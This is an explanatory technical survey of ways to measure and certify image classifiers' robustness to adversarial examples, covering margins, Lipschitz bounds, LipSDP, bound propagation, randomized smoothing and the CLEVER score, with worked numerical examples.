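# Attack-independent measures of neural network vulnerability to adversarial examples

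## What it means to measure vulnerability without an attack

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a score for each class it can recognise, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed by a small amount so that the network's answer becomes wrong. Often the change is too small for a person to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classification. Researchers usually measure a network's vulnerability by running an attack, an algorithm that searches for such changes, and counting how often it succeeds. The result depends on the attack as well as on the network. Attack-independent measures are meant to remove that dependence, although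 researchers use the phrase in several senses.

### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier with K classes is a function that turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into K class scores. The scores are called logits when a final step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, and the margin is that score minus the second-highest score. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072.

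Calling a change small requires a way to measure its size. The ℓ2 norm is the change's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a limit on it lets every pixel change at once, each by up to the same amount. Carlini and Wagner used both norms and a count of altered pixels, but warned that no such distance perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make. The most common one on CIFAR-10 allows any change with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

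*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines the minimum distortion of an input as the size of the smallest change that alters the network's prediction. The new prediction is certain to be wrong only if the original was correct. If the network already misclassifies a picture, the smallest change that alters its prediction might correct the error.

### A case with an exact answer

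For a linear classifier, the minimum distortion has a formula. With two classes, let g(x) = w·x + b be the predicted class's score minus the other's. This difference is the margin, and the decision boundary is where it equals zero. A change of ℓ2 length r lowers the margin most when it points directly opposite to w, and it then lowers the margin by r‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of w. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is therefore g(x)/‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ limit of t, the most damaging change moves every coordinate by t in the direction that lowers the margin. This lowers the margin by t‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the ℓ∞ distance is g(x)/‖w‖₁. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives both results.

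For weights (3, 4), whose ℓ2 length is 5, and a margin of 10, the boundary lies 10/5 = 2 away in ℓ2, and the smallest change that reaches it is (−1.2, −1.6). In ℓ∞ the boundary lies 10/7 ≈ 1.43 away, and the smallest change that reaches it is about (−1.43, −1.43). Neither change is the smallest under the other norm, because the first has an ℓ∞ size of 1.6 and the second has an ℓ2 length of about 2.02.

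The choice of norm can also change which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose a second classifier has weights (6, 0) and the same margin of 10, so its boundary lies 1.67 away in either norm. The first classifier is more robust in ℓ2 (2 against 1.67), but the second is more robust in ℓ∞ (1.67 against 1.43).

A large margin by itself is not evidence of robustness. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 raises a margin of 10 to 10,000, but the weights grow by the same factor, so the boundary doesn't move. With more than two classes, the runner-up's boundary may not be the nearest. If the runner-up trails by 10 and the difference between its weights and the winner's has length 5, its boundary is 2 away. If a third class trails by 12 and its difference has length 8, its boundary is only 1.5 away. Finding the nearest boundary therefore requires computing the ratio of margin to length for every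 rival class and taking the smallest.

The gap between the norms is large in high dimensions. With 3,072 weights of equal size, ‖w‖₁ is about 55 times ‖w‖₂, so a tiny change to every pixel adds up to a large change in the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, with the hypothesis that neural networks behave too linearly to resist such changes. It also introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the network's loss, a measure of its error. One network misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

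However, the linear picture is only an approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by tracing where networks switch from one linear piece to another. Inputs and their adversarial counterparts lay on different pieces, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Dividing a network's margin by its slope at x can therefore overestimate the distance to the boundary if the slope steepens along the way, or underestimate it if the slope flattens.

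### What an attack can and cannot establish

For most networks of practical size, then, the minimum distortion cannot be computed exactly and has to be bounded. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because it finds a change that alters the prediction, and the minimum distortion cannot be larger than that change. It does not show whether a smaller change would also work. A failed attack establishes no bound. A guarantee needs a lower bound, or certified radius, within which provably no change alters the prediction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which one working attack is enough to discredit a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

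The upper bounds that attacks give can be very loose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the same networks with three attacks, expressing the average distortion as a fraction of the image's length. Their own attack, DeepFool, treats the network as linear at the current point, moves to where the formula above puts the boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. For a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DeepFool gave 0.20, an older optimisation method gave 0.25 and the fast gradient sign method gave 1.0. For GoogLeNet, a large image network, DeepFool gave 0.0019 and the gradient sign method gave 0.047, about 25 times as much. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, since the researchers gave the gradient sign method a single step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Still, anyone relying on that method would have thought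 the network far more robust than it was. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change either.

DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an input that changes its classification. Other attacks limit the size of the change and search for the most damaging one within that limit. The best known of these is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the input or a random point near it and repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back to the nearest point inside the threat model if it falls outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they acknowledged that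 isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

The same paper made PGD the core of adversarial training, the defence that has held up best. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training instead lowers the average of each example's worst loss within the threat model, using PGD at each step to approximate that worst case. This lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified an average of 87.5% of unaltered images, about 12 points below the best ordinary network, and 53.4% of attacked images.

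That last figure comes from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to stop researchers from testing their own defences with weak or badly tuned attacks. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, a third attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a fourth that uses random search instead of gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under all four. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of 49 published defences, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One MNIST network fell from 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack is now the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports its result for every defence but ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy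 found in any evaluation. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy scores 0% there, and the leading entry scores 73.71%. The second-place entry scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but another attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

### Gradient masking

Many of these overestimates come from gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are useless for finding them. The scale of the network's scores alone can cause this. When the winning score is far above the others, the softmax probability is so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under one of their versions of PGD, which used the usual loss, but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant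 made PGD work far better without changing the network's predictions or decision boundaries.

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on some form of masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also listed warning signs of masking. For instance, random sampling may find adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none, or a larger budget may not raise the attack's success rate.

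AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that adds random noise to its input and combines predictions from several internal layers. AutoAttack left it with about 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack tailored to the defence lowered that to about 11% by averaging out the randomness and bypassing the combining step. Results also depend on the software used to run an attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result achieved by any attack in its collection. One of AutoAttack's components scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

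### Three meanings of "attack-independent"

This record is a clear reason to want a measure that does not rely on an attack. But the label "attack-independent" covers three properties, and a measure can have one without the others.

Some measures are attack-independent only in the sense that computing them doesn't involve running an attack. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) treat the network as a black box and use random noise to estimate, with high probability, an upper limit on its average error for a given size of disturbance. This is a sensible way to study faulty sensors but a poor guide to an adversary, because in a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a random change has to be about 55 times as long as the shortest adversarial one before its typical effect matches the margin. The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues,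 which estimates a lower bound by sampling, is also attack-independent in this sense. However, an estimate can be wrong, and any measure that relies on a network's gradients is exposed to the same gradient masking that defeats PGD.

In a much stronger sense, a measure is attack-independent if its result holds for every attack within a threat model, including attacks not yet invented. The linear formula has this property, and so does any certified radius. RobustBench lists one network that was trained to make its robustness easy to prove. The proof covers 32.24% of test images under the 8/255 limit, and the network still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies within this 0.4-point range, and no future attack within the limit can push it below 32.24%. A security engineer would want this kind of guarantee, but training for it left this network able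 to classify only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

Such a guarantee also applies only within its threat model. In the example with weights (3, 4), a proof that no ℓ∞ change below 1.43 succeeds implies that no ℓ2 change below 1.43 succeeds, but the true ℓ2 distance is 2. An ℓ∞ guarantee also doesn't protect against a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign, because both change some pixels by large amounts.

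The third meaning is that the measure assumes no threat model. One example is neuron sensitivity, the smallest change to one internal unit's output that alters the prediction. It does not specify which change to the input could cause that change in the unit. *OTI* (2026) proposes a measure that does not depend on the network either. It uses the intensity of an object's texture in a picture to indicate how easily an attacker could get the picture misclassified. Such measures do not by themselves show whether an attacker with a given budget would succeed. They may be more useful for explaining where brittleness comes from than for certifying that a system is safe.

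### The Jacobian and the directions a network amplifies

Several attack-independent measures start from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. It has one row per class score and one column per input value, so for CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. If J is the Jacobian at an input x, a very small change δ to x changes the scores by approximately Jδ.

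Among all changes of ℓ2 length 1, the one along the first right singular vector of J changes the scores the most, and the size of that effect is the first singular value. The second singular vector is the most amplified direction at right angles to the first, and so on. In the earlier example, suppose one class has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the other has a constant score of zero. The first singular value is then 5, and its direction is (0.6, 0.8), the line along which the shortest ℓ2 attack runs. The direction at right angles, (0.8, −0.6), has a singular value of zero, so moving along it doesn't change the scores.

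This agreement does not always hold. For example, if a network's two scores are 100x₁ + x₂ and 100x₁ − x₂, its most amplified direction is (1, 0), with a singular value of about 141. Movement in that direction changes both scores equally, so it never alters the prediction. The prediction depends only on x₂, whose singular value is about 1.4. Finding the direction that can change the prediction requires subtracting one row of the Jacobian from the other, which gives the gradient of the margin.

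The Jacobian also describes a network only at a single point. A network can be nearly flat at x and steep a short distance away, so a small singular value at x does not bound the minimum distortion. A guarantee requires a limit on how steep the network can become anywhere in the region around x.

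## Provable bounds from the Lipschitz constant

The usual limit on a network's steepness is its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. A local Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio within a region around one input. Dividing the network's margin by either constant gives a certified radius. Most research has gone into finding a constant small enough to make the radius useful.

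### From a margin to a certified radius

Take the predicted class c and one rival class j, and let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the difference between their scores. The network prefers c to j for as long as g is positive. If g has the Lipschitz constant L, a change δ can lower g by at most L‖δ‖, so

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x)/L, so no change below that size can raise j's score above c's. The smallest such ratio across all rival classes is the certified radius, which holds however an attacker chooses δ.

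The value of L comes from the gradient of g. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the change in g is the sum of many small steps, each equal to the gradient at that point multiplied by a small piece of δ. Hölder's inequality limits each step, because for any weights w, the product w·δ is at most ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, and ‖w‖_q is the most that a change with p-norm 1 can add to a linear function with weights w. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, which is why the formula for linear classifiers divides the margin by ‖w‖₁ when the attacker has an ℓ∞ limit. For a general network, L is the largest dual norm that the gradient of g reaches. The bound is exact for a linear classifier because its gradient is the same everywhere.

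In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), Hein and Andriushchenko proved this result for classifiers with continuous derivatives. Many networks don't meet that condition because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its derivative jumps at zero. Weng and colleagues extended the result to any function with a Lipschitz constant, including ReLU networks.

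Computing L directly for the score difference can give a much larger certified radius than combining the constants of the separate scores. In the earlier example with scores 100x₁ + x₂ and 100x₁ − x₂, the difference is 2x₂, so L is 2. Each score alone has a constant of about 100, and adding the two gives about 200, which makes the certified radius about 100 times too small. Another common shortcut multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores by √2, because a change of length 1 in the list can alter the difference between two entries by up to √2. This can be just as loose. The list here has a constant of about 141, so the shortcut also gives about 200.

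### The product of layer norms

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) proposed the simplest way to bound L for a deep network, which is to multiply together a bound for each layer. If one layer can stretch a change by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together can stretch it by at most L₁L₂. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The constant cancels out when two inputs are compared, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The layer's factor is therefore at most the norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. For ℓ2 this is the spectral norm, W's largest singular value. For ℓ∞ it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row (*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, 2018).

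The product of the layers' factors takes little computation and needs no data, but it can be enormous. Szegedy and colleagues found factors between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early image network. Leaving aside its normalisation layers, these multiply to about 790,000. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a margin of 10 would certify an ℓ2 radius of about 0.000009, far smaller than the 0.004 change from moving one colour value by a single brightness step. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that the bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, twenty layers with a factor of 2 each give a product of about a million.

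Szegedy and colleagues stressed that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large bounds do not imply that any exist. The product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant, even in a network with two inputs and two hidden units. Let the network's margin be f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x), where W₁ multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 1, and W₂ = (0.1, 1). The norm of W₁ is 10 and the norm of W₂ is about 1.005, so the product is about 10.05. But the second layer shrinks the direction that the first layer stretched. Where both units are active, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, whose gradient (1, 1) has length √2. The gradient is no longer than that anywhere else, so the true constant is √2, or about 1.41. A margin of 1 therefore certifies a radius of 0.71 with the true constant, but only 0.10 with the product. At the input (0.5, 0.5), 0.71 is also the exact distance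 to the nearest point where the margin falls to zero.

The product also depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. Dividing the first row of W₁ by 10 and multiplying the first entry of W₂ by 10 leaves f unchanged, because ReLU(10x₁) equals 10·ReLU(x₁). The product for the rescaled network is √2. Two networks that compute the same function, and so have the same adversarial examples, can therefore have product bounds that differ by a factor of seven.

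### Local bounds

Even the true global constant can certify a smaller radius than necessary. In the same network, the second unit is inactive at the input (1, −5) and stays inactive unless x₂ rises by 5. Near this input, f(x) depends only on x₁ and has a slope of 1. The margin is 1, so a local bound certifies a radius of 1, which is the exact value, whereas the global constant certifies 0.71.

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem uses a local Lipschitz constant, which bounds the gradient only within a ball of radius R around the input x. They reasoned that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat across large regions and steep only in the transitions between classes. Those transitions alone determine the global constant, however far they are from x. The certified radius is the margin divided by the local constant, or R if R is smaller, because the local constant does not bound the gradient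 outside the ball.

Choosing R involves a trade-off, because the certified distance cannot exceed R, but a larger ball can have a larger local Lipschitz constant. Suppose the margin is 1 and the local constant is 2 within a distance of 0.1, 2.5 within 0.3 and 4 within 0.5. The certified distances are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.25. The first two are limited by R, and the third by the larger constant. The theorem allows the user to pick the R that gives the largest certified distance, and Hein and Andriushchenko searched for it separately for each input.

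They tested the method on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Within a ball of radius R, a hidden unit's input can move by at most R times the length of its weight vector, which limits the unit's slope and so the gradient of the whole network. The local guarantees were on average about 1.4 times as large as the global ones for an MNIST network trained without regularisation, and nearly eight times as large for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

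That conclusion holds for networks trained without regard to the bound. Other networks are designed so that no layer can enlarge a change in its input, which keeps the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants at most 1 at any depth. Training can also encourage small local constants. Hein and Andriushchenko penalized the gradients of the score differences at the training points, and reported larger certified radii and larger distances to the adversarial examples their attack found. The penalty alone guarantees nothing between the training points, so one still has to calculate the certificate after training.

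### Exact constants and semidefinite programs

A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces. On each piece, every hidden unit is either on or off, and the network is linear. With one hidden layer, the gradient on a piece is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on. The exact Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient over all possible on-off patterns, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ of them. The units cannot be considered separately, because switching one on may lengthen or shorten the gradient depending on which others are on. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP.

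Virmaux and Scaman also proposed an approximation, SeqLip, that was up to eight times tighter than the product. The bounds for AlexNet remained extremely large, and the researchers could not tell whether the true constant was large too.

Semidefinite programming gives much tighter bounds without checking every pattern. The best-known method is LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, restate and extend. It compares two inputs that differ by Δx and whose outputs differ by Δy. Let Δvᵢ be the resulting difference in hidden unit i before ReLU, and Δzᵢ the difference after it. Since the slope of ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, Δzᵢ always lies between 0 and Δvᵢ, so the product Δzᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δvᵢ) is never positive. LipSDP then looks for non-negative weights λᵢ and the largest number F for which

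‖Δx‖² + Σ λᵢΔzᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δvᵢ) ≥ F‖Δy‖²

holds for all values of Δx and Δzᵢ, with Δvᵢ and Δy following from them through the weight matrices. For real pairs of inputs the sum is zero or negative, so the inequality implies ‖Δx‖² ≥ F‖Δy‖², and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/√F. Requiring the inequality to hold for all values amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Problems with this kind of constraint are called semidefinite programs, and standard software can solve them.

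In the two-unit example, λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 2 give F = 1/2, so LipSDP recovers the exact constant √2. A variant that needs less computation uses a single λ for each layer. Its best bound here is about 5.55, which certifies a radius of 0.18 for a margin of 1, compared with 0.10 from the product bound and 0.71 from the exact constant.

The main drawback of LipSDP is the amount of computation it needs, because its matrix covers all the layers at once. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on networks with 60 units per layer, it took about 4 seconds for 5 layers and 417 seconds for 25. Their method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, breaks the problem into a sequence of small ones, one for each layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth. At each layer, it also calculates the range of values that each unit can take within the chosen ball, and uses this to find a narrower range for the unit's slope.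 For example, a ReLU's slope is exactly 1 if its input stays positive and exactly 0 if its input stays negative.

The table shows some of their results for random networks with five inputs and a ball of radius 1. The last column is for the most accurate version of the method. LipSDP was too slow to run on the two larger networks as a whole, so the researchers split each into blocks of ten layers, processed the blocks in parallel on three processors and multiplied the results.

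| Network | Product of norms | LipSDP (global) | ECLipsE-Gen-Local (local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 layers of 60 units | 4,524 | 16.2 in 101 s | 28.3 in 41 s |
| 25 layers of 60 units | 106,596 | 7.9 in 417 s | 0.002 in 36 s |
| 40 layers of 100 units | 558 million | 443 in 625 s | 0.00005 in 661 s |
| 60 layers of 100 units | 4.9 trillion | 5,743 in 962 s | 6,496 in 1,109 s |

Both methods improve greatly on the product, but they should be compared with care because LipSDP's global bound has to allow for the network's steepest point anywhere, while ECLipsE-Gen-Local's bound only has to hold within a ball. In the third row, the local bound is 8.6 million times smaller than LipSDP's, mostly because the network happens to be almost flat within the ball. In the first and last rows, where ECLipsE-Gen-Local could exploit little or no flatness, its bound was slightly looser than LipSDP's. A faster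 version, which uses a formula instead of a solver, took 0.3 seconds for the network in the second row, but its bound was 206.

Shrinking the ball can make the local bound exact. For a network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product was about 31 billion. The local bound was about 940,000 for a radius of 1, 0.009 for a radius of 1/25, and 0.0015 for a radius of 1/3,125. The last figure equals the size of the gradient at the centre. The true local constant can't be smaller than that gradient, so no method could have given a tighter bound at that radius.

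Random networks are a limited test, so Xu and Sivaranjani also certified a network trained on MNIST, with three hidden layers of 128 units and a penalty that kept its Jacobian small. Over 20 test images, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.0122, compared with 0.0020 from the product. For eight of the images, the size of the ball limited the certified radius, as in the trade-off described above. The network failed on only 4.25% of the test set under PGD with a radius of 0.5, about 40 times the average certified radius. PGD may have missed some adversarial examples, but most of this gap probably comes from the looseness of the bound. At a radius of 0.5, the method computed the same local constant, 59.96, for all 20 images, which suggests that it had no useful local information left.

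### Bound propagation

Bound propagation can certify robustness without a Lipschitz constant, by calculating which scores the network can produce when its input varies within the threat model. The simplest version uses intervals. Under an ℓ∞ limit of t, each input value ranges from t below its original value to t above it. To find the lowest value that a unit in the next layer can take, the method combines positive weights with the lowest inputs and negative weights with the highest. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the limit can succeed.

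Interval bounds are fast to compute, but they don't account for dependencies between units. Suppose two hidden units both equal ReLU(x), and the margin is the first minus the second plus 1. The margin is then always 1. But if x ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, the interval method allows the first unit to be 0.4 while the second is 1.6, which gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin.

Linear relaxation avoids this error by expressing each bound as a linear function of the input, so that the two copies of x cancel. It introduces an error only at unstable units, whose input could be either positive or negative. For these units, it encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's input ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line runs from 0 at the left end to 3 at the right end. At an input of 0, this line allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer,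 so the method may return "unknown" for an input that is safe.

Branch-and-bound methods settle these cases by splitting the problem in two at an unstable unit, with the unit's input positive in one subproblem and negative in the other. Each subproblem has one fewer source of error. Repeated splitting eventually produces a definite answer, but k unstable units may require up to 2ᵏ subproblems. Han and Kim (2025) explain in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* that the number of unstable units makes complete verification infeasible for larger networks. They replace the ReLUs that contribute most to the error with linear functions, which need no relaxation, and then retrain the network. They report that this tightened the local Lipschitz constant and improved certified robustness.

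Comparing verification results requires considering network size, perturbation radius and accuracy together. Han and Kim's largest network had 17 million parameters, far more than the networks Xu and Sivaranjani tested, and verification ran out of memory fewer than ten times. But their threat model was mild, with an ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. The provably robust network on RobustBench is certified at 8/255, but its accuracy on unaltered images is low.

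### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers by certifying a different classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

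σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 if p is 0.9 and 1.16 if p is 0.99.

This bound also divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Φ⁻¹(p) acts as the margin, since it reaches zero when p falls to one half. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ for any original network. The worst case is a flat decision boundary, because p falls no faster for a boundary of any other shape with the same initial p. If a fraction p of the noisy copies falls on the correct side of a flat boundary, the boundary is exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) away, and moving the input that far leaves half of the copies on each side.

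Because the method uses only the network's predictions, it applies to networks too large or complex for bound propagation. Han and Kim describe its guarantees as scalable but probabilistic. The probability p has to be estimated from samples, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the user can be 99.9% confident only that p is above about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but hides detail in the image, so accuracy falls. Most importantly, the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so there is no guarantee if the original network is run once per image without noise.

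### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate in one norm may give only a weak guarantee in another. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 5/255, because changing all 3,072 input values by the same amount produces a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is about 55 times its ℓ∞ norm. The certificate therefore does not cover the standard ℓ∞ threat model of 8/255.

Like rotations and stickers, many other harmless-looking changes lie outside these limits. For example, brightening every pixel by 10/255 is barely visible but exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

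Each certificate also applies to only one input. If a method certifies 60% of a test set, that is evidence about similar pictures but doesn't guarantee that any new one is robust. A user can run the method on the new picture, but if it isn't certified, an adversarial example may or may not exist. A certificate shows only that the classifier's answer is stable, and the answer may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" has a constant margin and a Lipschitz constant of zero, so its certified radius is infinite on every input. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

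A radius can be too large. Some changes to a picture turn one digit into another, and a classifier that ignored them would be wrong. Hein and Andriushchenko found that for some of their more robust classifiers, the change needed to alter the prediction was large enough to change the correct answer too.

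## Estimating the local Lipschitz constant by sampling: the CLEVER score

Most of the methods in the previous section either give loose bounds or need too much computation for large image networks. Weng and colleagues gave up a guaranteed bound so that their method could scale to larger networks. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), divides the margin by an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, based on the network's gradients at random points around the input. It can handle networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

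### From sampled gradients to a score

The calculation is done separately for each rival class. As before, g is the predicted class's score minus the rival's, and the calculation requires the largest dual norm of g's gradient within a ball of radius R around the input. The gradient at a single point is quick to compute, but checking every point in a ball with thousands of dimensions is impossible.

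Weng and colleagues therefore draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball, compute the gradient norm at each and keep only the largest. They do this 500 times and fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper endpoint, to the 500 maxima. The fitted endpoint is their estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, or R if R is smaller. For an untargeted score, which covers a change to any wrong class, they repeat the calculation for each wrong class and take the smallest result.

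Suppose the margin is 10, the largest sampled norm is 38 and the fitted endpoint is 40. The score is then 10/40 = 0.25, whereas dividing by the sampled maximum would give 0.26. A sampled maximum cannot exceed the true constant, so using it directly can make the radius too large but never too small. The fitted endpoint is meant to correct this error.

The full procedure needs 512,000 gradients for each rival class, computed in 500 batches. On a single graphics card of the time, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a compact ImageNet network, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. That is about 24 minutes per image and rival class for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3. Covering all 999 rival classes would take about 51 days per image for Inception-v3. The researchers computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar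 scores, which cuts the time by a factor of five to ten.

### What extreme value theory assumes

The choice of distribution comes from a theorem about the largest of n independent random draws from the same distribution. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper endpoint. Its formula gives the probability that the maximum is at most y, for y below the endpoint a, as

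exp(−((a − y)/b)^c),

where b sets the spread of the maxima and c describes how thinly they are scattered near the endpoint.

The shape c determines how far the fit must extrapolate. Suppose the share of the ball where the gradient norm lies within t of its maximum is (t/s)^c, for some range s. The largest of n samples then typically falls short of the maximum by about s/n^(1/c). With c = 1 and 1,024 samples, the shortfall is about a thousandth of s. With c = 10, it is half of s, and 512,000 samples reduce it only to about 27% of s, so the estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve.

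Gradient norms in a network with a finite Lipschitz constant are bounded, which rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel family, because the maxima of some bounded quantities follow a Gumbel distribution. A reverse Weibull curve with a large c looks much like a Gumbel curve, so very different endpoints can fit the same maxima almost equally well.

ReLU networks have a more basic problem. Weng and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, because the network is linear on each of its pieces. If the steepest pieces fill a share p of the ball, a batch of n points includes at least one point from those pieces with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. The batch maximum therefore converges to a single value instead of following a reverse Weibull distribution, so the theorem does not apply. If p is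 very small and the batch has only 1,024 points, the maxima can still vary smoothly enough to fit a curve, but the curve may not end at the slope of the steepest piece.

The researchers checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the observed maxima with the fitted curve. The curve passed for at least 93% of the images in every setting. This is weaker support than it appears, because the test's usual thresholds assume a curve chosen in advance and are too lenient for one fitted to the same data. The test also measures the fit only where there are data, whereas the score depends on the curve's endpoint, which lies beyond the observed maxima.

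The samples also lie far from the picture. The researchers set R to 5 in all their experiments. The share of an ℓ2 ball within a distance r of its centre is (r/R)^d, or (r/5)^3,072 for CIFAR-10, so the chance that a random point lies within 4.9 of the picture is about one in 10²⁷. Practically every sample is therefore almost 5 away, although the attacks in the paper fooled CIFAR-10 networks with changes of around 0.2. If a network is steep only close to the picture, the sampling will miss the steep region.

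### Tests on 11 networks

Weng and colleagues compared the score with attacks on four MNIST networks, four CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 sets each contained a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two versions of the convolutional network with different defences. One defence, defensive distillation, trains a network on softened class probabilities from another network. The other replaces ReLU with a bounded version that caps its output. The stronger ℓ2 attack, Carlini and Wagner's, uses numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. It succeeded on every image, so the average size of its changes is an upper bound on the average minimum distortion.

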